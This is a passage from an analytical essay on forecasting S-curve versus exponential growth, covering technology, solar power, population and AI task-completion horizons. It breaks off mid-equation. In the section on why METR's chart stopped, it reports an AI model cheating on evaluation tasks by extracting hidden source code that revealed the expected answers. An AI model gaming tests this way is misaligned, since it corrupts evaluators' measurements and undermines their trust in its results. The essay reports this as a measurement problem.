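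Real forecasts are harder than this because errors often persist from one year to the next, as in Farmer and Lafond's model of technology costs, and nobody can be sure the true curve is logistic. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write S-curve growth as a growth rate multiplied by a damping term, which falls from 1 to 0 as the quantity approaches its ceiling. In a logistic curve, this term falls steadily from the start. But it could instead stay at 1 until the quantity reaches half its ceiling and then begin to fall. Growth would be exactly exponential up to that point, and even unlimited, error-free data from before it could not reveal the ceiling.

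They give a more realistic example with two simulated epidemics, each in a population where a tenth of the people differ from the rest in immunity and incubation period. The case counts match for 18 days and then diverge sharply. Sales of new products can behave the same way if enthusiasts buy first and have little in common with later customers.

### How accurate are fitted ceilings?

Alain Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted about 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the fitted ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives 95% confidence for much the same case.

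The rule roughly agrees with the last row of the table, but it is hard to use, because a forecaster has to know the ceiling to tell when the data cover half the curve. Forecasts become much more accurate later in the curve. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits a curve to US oil extracted by traditional methods and puts the uncertainty of its ceiling at only 2.8%, with 95% confidence. However, the data already covered 85% of the curve, which left little to forecast.

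Fitted curves also tend to level off too early and too low. Modis warns that every fitting program flattens the curve as early and as low as the data allow, so he runs several fits with different weights and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years. Sandberg and colleagues found a similar bias in a simulated epidemic. The estimated midpoint stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real midpoint arrived, so early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level. They suggest treating such estimates as lower bounds, unless there is reason to think that damping sets in early.

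The choice of period can matter even more than the fitting method. Modis fitted one S-curve to world population since 1900, and it flattens during this century. He fitted another to population since the year 0 and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, give or take 75%.

### Is there only 7 to 14 times left to grow?

Modis nevertheless estimates the ceilings of trends that still look exponential. He reasons that a trend that has not yet visibly bent has reached at most about 13% of its ceiling, so the ceiling is at least seven times the current level. Kurzweil says that many technologies are near the "knee" of their curve, where growth begins to transform society. Modis argues that nothing below about 10% of its ceiling can have a serious impact on society, just as a seedling below a tenth of its final height is easily trampled. In his three examples, US oil, transistors per chip and world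 population, the knee comes at 7% to 13% of the ceiling. He concludes that the ceiling is at most 14 times the level at the knee, which he considers too low for a singularity.

The lower bound is valid in principle, but noisy data weaken it. In the example above, data that end at 13% saturation are compatible with a ceiling of 34, only 2.6 times the current level.

The data don't imply the upper bound, because a trend at a millionth of its ceiling also looks exponential. The bound depends on the 10% rule and three examples, and Modis chose the ceiling himself for one of them, transistors per chip. The rule also confuses a technology's impact, which depends on what it can do now, with its saturation, which depends on how much better it will eventually become. Intel's Poulson processor of 2012 had 3.1 billion transistors, and each of the two pieces of silicon in Nvidia's Blackwell processor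 of 2024 has 104 billion. Chips in 2012 were therefore at most at 3% of their ceiling, yet they already ran the world's phones, banks and factories.

### Modis's forecasts for chips, the Internet and the US economy

Modis made three forecasts between 2005 and 2012 that later figures can test.

- *Transistors per chip.* He expected less than an eightfold increase before a ceiling in the late 2020s, and took Poulson as a sign that growth was already slowing. That implies a ceiling below 25 billion. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor from 2023, has 92 billion. From Poulson to one half of a Blackwell, the count doubled about every 2.4 years, so growth did slow, but only a little.

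- *Internet users.* He forecast in 2005 that the share of people online outside the US and the EU would level off at 33% in about ten years. He thought that growth would resume eventually, after a decade or so of stagnation. By 2025 the share was about 70%. His ceilings for the US (72%) and the EU (67%) were also too low, since more than 90% of people in both are now online.

- *US economic output.* He found that an S-curve fitted the inflation-adjusted figures three times better than an exponential, and concluded that growth would slow progressively from 2013. It averaged about 2.4% a year from 2012 to 2024, up from about 1.9% in the previous decade, which included the financial crisis. He was right that the economy had fallen behind its twentieth-century exponential, but the slowdown did not continue.

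All three forecasts erred in the direction Modis himself had warned about in 2007, but their errors do not show that these trends have no ceiling.

### Solar power and the bend that was always about to come

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, made the same kind of error about solar power for two decades. In its outlooks of 2002 to 2010, it forecast that the world would add between 1 and 5 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2015, according to *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), an article in the Greenpeace publication Unearthed. The world actually added 50 GW that year.

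The researcher Auke Hoekstra plotted the IEA's successive solar outlooks on one chart. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how each outlook holds yearly additions near their latest level, and the next starts higher and goes flat again. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that the IEA's main scenario that year had additions falling to 90 GW a year by 2035. The world added 664 GW in 2025, according to *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* (2026), a statement from the industry trade body SolarPower Europe.

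The IEA's scenarios work out the effects of stated policies or targets, so a miss is not quite the same as a failed forecast. But its more ambitious scenarios were also too low. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer studied three decades of outlooks, and they write in pv magazine that the 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions had solar additions peaking at 657 GW a year in 2040. The industry reached that level fifteen years early. Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* shows that Greenpeace's projections were too low as well, so hostility to solar was not the cause.

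The bend may now have come. Growth in yearly additions fell from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, and pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026) reports that the market is on course to shrink in 2026 for the first time in over twenty years. Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) attributes this mainly to policy changes in China, the US and Pakistan, and forecasts a recovery from 2027. The IEA's latest forecast, reported in Touriño Jacobo's *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (2026), implies about 600 GW a year, once again close to the current level. This forecast could be right, but because the IEA has predicted a bend repeatedly, one success would not show that it can tell when a bend is coming.

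### Bends that came as predicted

Some predictions of a bend have succeeded. Modis fitted a curve to AIDS deaths in the US up to 1988, when many people feared unlimited growth, and forecast a ceiling of 2.3% of all deaths. Deaths levelled off near that ceiling by about 1995, then fell as treatment improved. Modis credits a natural mechanism by which society limits such threats, but a good fit doesn't show whether the cause was that mechanism, changes in behaviour or early medicines. When he updated the curve ten years later, he found that the authorities had revised some of his original data by as much as 80%, so luck may have played a part.

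The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that US oil production would peak around 1970, and it did. His prediction of a world peak between 1985 and 2000 failed, as Sandberg and colleagues note, and so did many later forecasts of a world peak. US production passed its 1970 level in the late 2010s because fracking opened up oil that older methods could not reach. The S-curve held for traditional extraction, but fracking started another one, much as Kurzweil would expect.

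### "About as long again"

If forecasters can't date the bend by fitting a curve, they still need a default expectation. In May 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, recommended Lindy's law for trends nobody understands: a trend should last about as long again as it already has. He argues that although every exponential must end, people keep predicting that the end will come right now.

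The rule follows from assuming that we observe the trend at a random moment in its life. Suppose it has lasted A years and will last L in total, so that A/L is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. It will last at least T more years if L is at least A + T, which means that A/L is at most A/(A + T). Therefore:

chance of at least T more years = A/(A + T)

The chance is one half when T equals A, so "about as long again" is the median. The average is infinite because a few trends last enormously long. Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/9, or 78%, leaving a 22% chance that it ends sooner.

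The formula is a Pareto distribution, and Alexander admits that he doesn't know what assuming one means for AI. It suits things with no typical lifespan. It would be wrong for dogs, because it would give a fourteen-year-old dog an even chance of reaching 28. It would also be wrong for trends that ended at random with the same risk each year, because their age would have no bearing on how long they had left. Squaring the formula gives another Pareto distribution, in which long lives are rarer and the chance of an end within two years rises from 22% to 40%.

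The start date matters just as much. If AI's trend began in 2017, which Alexander also considers, the chance of it ending within two years is 18%. Counting from 2024, when the first models were trained to reason at length, makes it 50%, and counting from about 1945, when exponential growth in computing began, makes it 2%. Each date is defensible but marks the start of a different trend, and the rule gives no way to choose among them. People also tend to ask when a trend will end after it has become impressive or begun to falter, so the moment of observation isn't random.

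Sandberg and colleagues mention a similar rule by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott and refer readers to criticism by the physicist Carlton Caves. They think the rule can help to date a midpoint if the starting time is known, but they urge caution. Its assumption fits less well for estimating a ceiling from the current level, because an S-curve is near its bottom or top most of the time, so the current level is least likely to be halfway up. They still consider the rule informative about how high the curve can rise.

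Past cases don't settle the matter. By 2012, transistor counts had been doubling regularly for about forty years, so the rule gave an 80% chance that the doubling would last another decade. That was a better forecast than the one from Modis's S-curve. But in 1976, the airspeed record had been rising for seventy years, so the rule gave only a one-in-eight chance that the rise would stop within a decade. Nobody has broken the record since.

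The rule is most useful as a check on overconfidence. Under the rule, a seven-year-old trend has only about a 26% chance of lasting another twenty years, so anyone who is sure it will last that long needs a reason. So does anyone who says it will almost certainly end within two years, and the fact that all trends end isn't enough.

### When knowing the mechanism helps

Alexander considers the rule a last resort and would rather forecast from the process that produces the trend. This works best when the process sets a ceiling that can be known without the growth data. For example, the share of people online can't exceed 100%, and the physics of light and the eye limits how efficient a lamp can be.

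In an epidemic where each infected person initially infects R others and the population mixes evenly, new infections start to decline once a share of 1 − 1/R is immune. If R is 3, that share is two-thirds, which could not be worked out from a curve fitted to the first few hundred cases. But Sandberg and colleagues point out that early estimates of R are uncertain, and that people change their behaviour in response to forecasts.

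Knowing a curve's growth rate can also help in estimating its ceiling. In 500 simulations of an S-curve with a ceiling of 1, Sandberg and colleagues estimated the ceiling from five noisy readings taken before the midpoint. The average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied the true rate. Supplying the rate removed most of the bias, but individual estimates varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.19 instead of 0.14.

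A mechanism is less helpful when it establishes only that some limit exists. Everyone who forecast the peak of world oil production knew that the amount of oil was finite, but the amount worth extracting kept changing with prices and technology. Forecasts for a series of technologies have the same difficulty. An engineer may be able to calculate the limit of one design, but the limit of the next depends on an invention that does not yet appear in the data.

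## Is AI progress exponential, or one more S-curve?

By late 2026, AI was still improving exponentially on the most widely cited measure, the length of the software tasks it can complete, and the growth rate had risen. An S-curve published in February 2026 put the inflection point in June 2025, but later models have gone far beyond the ceiling it implied. The evidence of exponential improvement is weaker for work that a computer can't check. The tests have also become too easy to measure the best models precisely.

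### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long humans take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The original 170 tasks came mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI then attempts the same tasks several times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve to the scores:

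chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon, and β measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. On this curve, its chance of success is 80% on a 70-minute task and 40% on a 24-hour one.

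The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, adds that the human times are for people new to a project, who are slower than those who know it well. The 50% success rate is also an average over very different tasks. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

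### From seven months to about four

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR forecast that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month.

Growth then sped up. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that draws on METR's data file, gives a doubling time of 129 days for models since 2023, with a 95% range of 104 to 158 days. That is about sevenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the earlier rate. These are the last models METR measured in this way:

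| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% range | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 3.9–11.6 hours | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 3.1–12.8 hours | 54 minutes |
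| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 hours | 3.1 hours |

Even people who follow the trend closely have underestimated it. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a leading horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly more than the older trend implied. Opus 4.6 reached about half that within seven weeks, and Cotra (2026), by then working at METR, called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

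The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. METR treats each human time as exact, although some come from only a few attempts and others are expert estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with that uncertainty included. Systematic errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would be wrong if the people METR timed on harder tasks were more skilled than those it timed on easier ones, which the reanalysis could not check.

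### Why the chart stopped in May 2026

METR added its last point, for Mythos, on 8 May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks in its enlarged set take people that long, so a few successes or failures can greatly change the result.

Cheating made the problem worse. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. If the horizon doubles every 129 days, the gap between the lowest and highest figures equals about nineteen months of progress.

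METR published a replacement in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). The new set includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the one-week figure is less precise than the horizons on the old chart, but it is about twice what the older trend implied for the end of 2026.

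### An S-curve with a ceiling of a few hours

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues argued that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as an exponential. They fitted a single logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 models that had led the field between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, which would mean the fastest growth was already over.

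The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, which means a typical miss of about 5 minutes compared with 18. But mean squared error gives most of the weight to the last few models. Suppose a curve is 20% too high for both GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5, with one of 137. It misses GPT-4 by 0.8 minutes and GPT-5 by 27. After squaring, the GPT-5 error counts almost 1,200 times as much, although both errors are 20%.

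METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, so equal percentage errors count equally. This suits the data better than fitting the raw horizons, because the uncertainty in a horizon grows with its size. The range for Opus 4.5 runs from about half the estimate to twice it, and an error of 18 minutes is tiny by comparison. But the logarithmic fit also weights GPT-2 as heavily as GPT-5 in estimating where the trend is heading, so it can be slow to reflect a recent bend.

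Ge and colleagues also fitted a model with two components:

horizon = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability)

*Base ability* comes mainly from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. *Reasoning ability* comes from further training that teaches the model to work through a problem at length before answering, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Each follows its own S-curve. The fit put the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and for reasoning ability in June 2026.

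This model had a squared error of 204, compared with 2,875 for a version that used exponentials instead of S-curves. The gap is weaker evidence for S-curves than it looks, because the errors depend on how Ge and colleagues fitted each curve as well as on its shape. The exponential version includes METR's simple exponential as a special case, when γ₂ is zero, so it could have matched METR's error of 340. It did worse only because they fitted it to the success or failure of individual attempts.

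They acknowledge that these comparisons are not fair and that they tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it. An S-curve has an extra parameter that helps it fit the last few points, so it can score better on such a test even if growth is exponential. They describe their aim as showing how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. The midpoint of their single S-curve fell only eight months before they published, which is consistent with the bias that Sandberg and colleagues found towards midpoints near the forecast date.

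Later models provide a better test. The paper does not state the ceiling of the single S-curve, but a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, the leading models around June 2025 were o3, at 1 hour 32 minutes, and Grok 4, at 1 hour 50 minutes, so the ceiling is roughly three to four hours. METR put Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours in December 2025, before the paper came out, and Mythos later reached more than four times the ceiling. Even the low ends of the ranges for Opus 4.6 and Mythos are above the ceiling.

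The two-component model is harder to rule out because its forecast stays close to METR's until July 2026. Seven-month doublings from GPT-5 would give a horizon of about seven hours by then. Both components would be past their midpoints, so each could at most double again, keeping the horizon below 28 hours. The working-week figure of about 40 hours is above that limit, which counts against the model, though less decisively because the figure comes from the new set of tasks.

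Jin and colleagues expect a slowdown around 2035–2040, but they counted AI systems and papers instead of measuring ability, so their forecast is not a competing estimate of when gains in ability will slow. The number of papers could keep growing after the technology had stopped improving, as people found uses for it, or fall while a few secretive companies made rapid progress.

### Are equal multiples of time equal gains?

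*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) shows that raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes a smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though the two gains look equal on METR's chart. Using METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks, Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for AI and compared that with how long it took people. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were barely harder. A slight improvement in a model could therefore raise its time horizon quickly within that range.

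They replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and log time with a flexible curve shared by all the AIs. To test it, they left out about a fifth of the task families at a time and predicted the results for those families from the rest. Their estimates beat a refined version of METR's method on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the estimates for the strongest models hardly changed.

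Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. They estimated each AI's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost exactly (an R² of 0.996 on a logarithmic scale), so the flat stretch did not create the trend. The exponential growth in hours on METR's chart corresponds to nearly linear growth in ability.

The same progress can take a third shape. If β is 0.6, METR's formula gives these results on a one-hour task as a model's horizon repeatedly quadruples:

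| Horizon | Chance of success on a one-hour task | Log-odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75 minutes | 16% | −1.66 |
| 15 minutes | 30% | −0.83 |
| 1 hour | 50% | 0 |
| 4 hours | 70% | 0.83 |
| 16 hours | 84% | 1.66 |
| 64 hours | 92% | 2.50 |

If the rows are equally spaced in time, the horizon grows exponentially, the success rate follows an S-curve, and the log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rise in a straight line. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims of exponential progress need a measure with equal steps, like degrees of temperature, and that no available measure of AI has them. This is less of a problem for computing, because twice as many calculations per second is a doubling on any chart.

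A ceiling is a more meaningful idea here than an inflection point. If AI stops improving, all of these measures go flat, but the inflection point depends on the measure. In the table, the success rate has an inflection point when the horizon is one hour, while the horizon itself has none. Whether AI passed its inflection point in June 2025 therefore depends partly on the measure chosen. A ceiling of four hours can be tested by checking whether any model exceeds it.

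The conversion from time to difficulty could also mislead forecasters in future. Suppose ability rises steadily and the horizon doubles every four months. If each doubling of task length beyond 30 hours adds twice as much difficulty as before, the horizon will start to double only every eight months, even though AI progress hasn't slowed. If difficulty instead rises unusually slowly with task length over some range, the horizon will grow faster there even though AI progress hasn't sped up. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the present relationship between length and difficulty will hold for longer tasks. METR (2026) raised a related problem in January. Its tasks are self-contained, while most months-long human work requires collaboration, so people could extend the task set in several reasonable ways and get quite different trends.

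### A second yardstick

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. Like Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, it estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the AIs together, so it can compare models that took different tests. Because it does not convert ability into human time, it avoids the problem with the 2-to-30-minute tasks, but a point on the index has no everyday meaning.

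Progress has sped up on this index too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR assessment that found Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Whatever the cause, progress should be slowing if it follows an S-curve past its inflection point. But the result covers only one company, and, as with any other measure, the index's points may not represent equal amounts of progress.

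Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures that focus heavily on programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that gives models no outside tools. Programming and mathematics suit *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for successful attempts, because a computer can check the answers. Epoch warns that the acceleration may be limited to fewer areas than it appears. It also notes that WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in pace hard to detect.

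Results on judgement are weaker but improving. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in METR's new set, models designed tests of AI for METR to use, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But on test design, Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while the best models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Two grades are too few to fit a curve to.

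The gap is larger for real work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons inferred from METR's chart and the Epoch index. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons are 33 times the real one at OpenAI and 41 times the real one at Google. Faisal reports the real horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

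If the gap stayed constant at 33 times, or about five doublings, real work would follow the same exponential about 21 months late, so the gap alone would not show that growth is levelling off. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October 2026. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. But four months is a short period, and staff may hand over harder work as the models improve, which would hold the measured horizon down.

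### A cascade of S-curves?

Kurzweil's theory would explain these trends as a series of stages, each following its own S-curve, that together sustain exponential progress. Pre-training drove progress until about 2024, and reasoning training took over as progress from pre-training slowed. A third stage, training models as agents that use tools over many steps, may now be taking over.

The timing fits reasonably well. Horizons began to grow faster around when reasoning models appeared, and the gains have been largest where reinforcement learning works best. In Ge and colleagues' fit, the midpoint of base ability falls two months after o1-preview's release. But their theorem on products of S-curves does not explain the faster growth, because the growth rate in it can only fall as the components saturate.

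The fit does not show that there were two S-curves either, because the model assumed two from the start, and one that assumed three would have produced three. It also does not show that pre-training has stalled, since reasoning needs a strong base model to work on, and a better base may make reasoning training more effective. This dependence makes the stages different from Kurzweil's paradigms in computing. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes, but a reasoning model still contains the product of pre-training, and an agent contains the products of both pre-training and reasoning training.

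To test the idea, researchers would have to measure each stage separately. They could, for example, switch off extended reasoning and see whether performance levels off across successive models. They would also have to say in advance what counts as a new stage. Ge and colleagues forecast a plateau unless another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives. If progress continues, a defender of their model can call agent training that breakthrough, while a critic can call it more of the same reinforcement learning. Without an agreed definition, the cascade is a plausible description of the past few years, but it can't predict when AI will stall.

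The account does suggest one kind of slowdown. A new type of training starts with a small share of a company's computing power, so the company can expand it much faster than its total computing budget grows. Raising the share from 1% to 50% gives the new training fifty times as much computing power, but that can happen only once. After that, it can grow only as fast as the budget. Progress might then slow to roughly its earlier rate while still far from any ceiling.

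Such a slowdown would delay a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, by only about a year and a half. If the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months would bring it to 2,000 hours in mid-2028, and doubling every seven months would do so in early 2030.

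## Would AI that does AI research change the shape of growth?

AI that does AI research could make growth speed up again. For most of history, a larger economy fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas enlarged the economy. This loop broke in the twentieth century, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Companies can copy AI much faster than people can raise children, so AI could restore the loop. But growth would keep speeding up only if each improvement added research capacity faster than further improvements got harder to find. Evidence from late 2026 does not settle whether it would.

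### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960, three members of an electrical engineering department forecast that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that people who communicate can join forces against nature, so a larger population should grow at a faster rate. Their best fit was a hyperbola:

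population = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the calendar year. The doubling time is always about half the time left before the predicted date, which makes it 33 years in 1960 and five in 2016. The exact day was a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the biologist Joel Cohen says it was von Foerster's birthday and the fitted date had a margin of five and a half years either way.

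| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

Accounts differ on when the formula failed. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) puts the break in 1961, while the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it came around 1993. The first date refers to the growth rate and the second to the total population. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) notes that population growth peaked in the 1960s. It was then about 2% a year, faster than the formula required, so the real population ran ahead of the curve for a while. The formula's growth rate overtook the real one in the early 1970s, but its total did not overtake the real population until the mid-1990s, about twenty years later.

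Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. The pattern had lasted for two thousand years, but it broke down about a dozen years after they published it.

### One hyperbola or several exponentials?

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson looks at economic output instead of population. He describes two million years of world output as three periods of exponential growth, each far faster than the one before.

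| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson then estimated that a fourth growth mode would have a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks if the next jump resembled earlier ones. In the abstract of a later version, he gives a doubling time in days and writes that the record only "weakly suggests" it.

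The caution is justified, because human history contains only two such jumps. Hanson takes a third from the evolution of animal brains, which is not economic growth. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is also an extrapolation. When Hanson revised the paper in 2000, output was doubling about every 15 years. He said this was because the world was still moving slowly into the industrial mode, but growth has since stayed far below the rate he projected. His method also failed on timing, since the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996 if industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming.

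Alexander, drawing on a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, prefers a single hyperbola. On this view, total output stayed on the same trend through the Industrial Revolution, but it had begun to grow faster than population could, so the gains raised incomes instead of feeding more people. In Hanson's data, the best-fitting hyperbola has an average error of 10%, compared with 1.7% for the three-mode model, but that model also has more adjustable parameters.

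Ancient data are too poor to decide between these accounts. If estimates of the population in the year 1 are wrong by a factor of 1.5, which is quite possible, the apparent speed-up in growth over the next 1,500 years could disappear. David Roodman, who built a statistical model of long-run growth, wrote in a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that with such bad data, elaborate mathematics may be no more informative than verbal argument.

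### Why growth stopped speeding up

Modern records are much better, and they show a slowdown. World output grew by 5% to 6% a year in the mid-1960s but has recently grown by about 3%. The economy doubled three times in between, which in earlier centuries had normally brought faster growth.

The usual explanation is that the loop between output and ideas broke because population stopped keeping pace with output. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* points out that population growth could not double the economy much faster than every 10 to 20 years without radical changes in fertility. Families also chose to have fewer children than they could afford. As Alexander puts it, "tractors can't invent things", so machines made up for the missing workers but not for the missing inventors.

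This explains why growth stopped accelerating better than it explains why growth fell, because the number of researchers kept rising after 1960. Growth probably fell partly because new ideas have become harder to find. A slowdown also doesn't have to be permanent. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory*, which presents Roodman's model, notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the Enlightenment.

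Alexander argues that AI could restart the loop by turning money directly into researchers. If a growing economy could buy more AI researchers, and they made it grow faster, hyperbolic growth could resume until something else ran short.

### The condition for runaway growth

A standard economic model of research makes this argument precise:

dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × S^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much work it does on a fixed set of chips. S is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant. As in the earlier model of chip research, β measures how quickly improvements get harder. The new exponent, λ, measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers.

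When people do the research, better software does not create more researchers. But suppose AI does all of it. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so S rises in proportion to A. Replacing S with A, and dividing both sides by A, gives:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ/β is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and growth is hyperbolic. If λ/β equals 1, growth is exponential. If it is below 1, growth slows but never stops. The table uses a β of 0.5 and an efficiency that starts at 1 and initially doubles once a year.

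| λ/β | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | 190 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,024 | 1 million |
| 1.2 | 70 | 135,000 | no finite value |
| 1.5 | 3,100 | no finite value | no finite value |

Past research gives some idea of the ratio. When a technology improves at a steady rate, growth in research labour exactly offsets the rising difficulty, so:

λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of S

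Bloom and colleagues found that chip density grew by 35% a year while research effort grew by 7%, a ratio of 5. For the US economy, productivity grew by less than 2% a year and research effort by about 5%, a ratio of roughly a third. Neither ratio settles the question for AI, because doubling a chip's density does not double the number of chip designers, and the economy includes many activities that AI research does not depend on.

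Software is a closer comparison. In 2024, Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated the ratio for linear programming, which finds the best way to divide up limited resources. They got about 1.1 with one method and 1.5 with another. Growth would explode at either value, but an estimate of 1.1 leaves little room for error.

The model also assumes that doubling the number of copies of an AI doubles the research labour. Critics object that copies share blind spots and lack the variety of ideas that different people bring. Defenders reply that copies can learn different specialities, and that a company that keeps hiring people must eventually accept less talented ones.

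Experiments are a more serious problem, because they use chips as well as labour. Suppose the two matter equally, so that doubling labour alone produces half as many doublings in the pace of research as doubling both. If the number of chips is fixed, λ is then halved, a ratio of 1.2 falls to 0.6, and growth slows down instead of exploding.

### How a ceiling turns the explosion into an S-curve

No software can become infinitely efficient on a fixed set of chips. The model can include a ceiling, M, in the same way as a logistic curve:

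dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β) × (1 − A/M)

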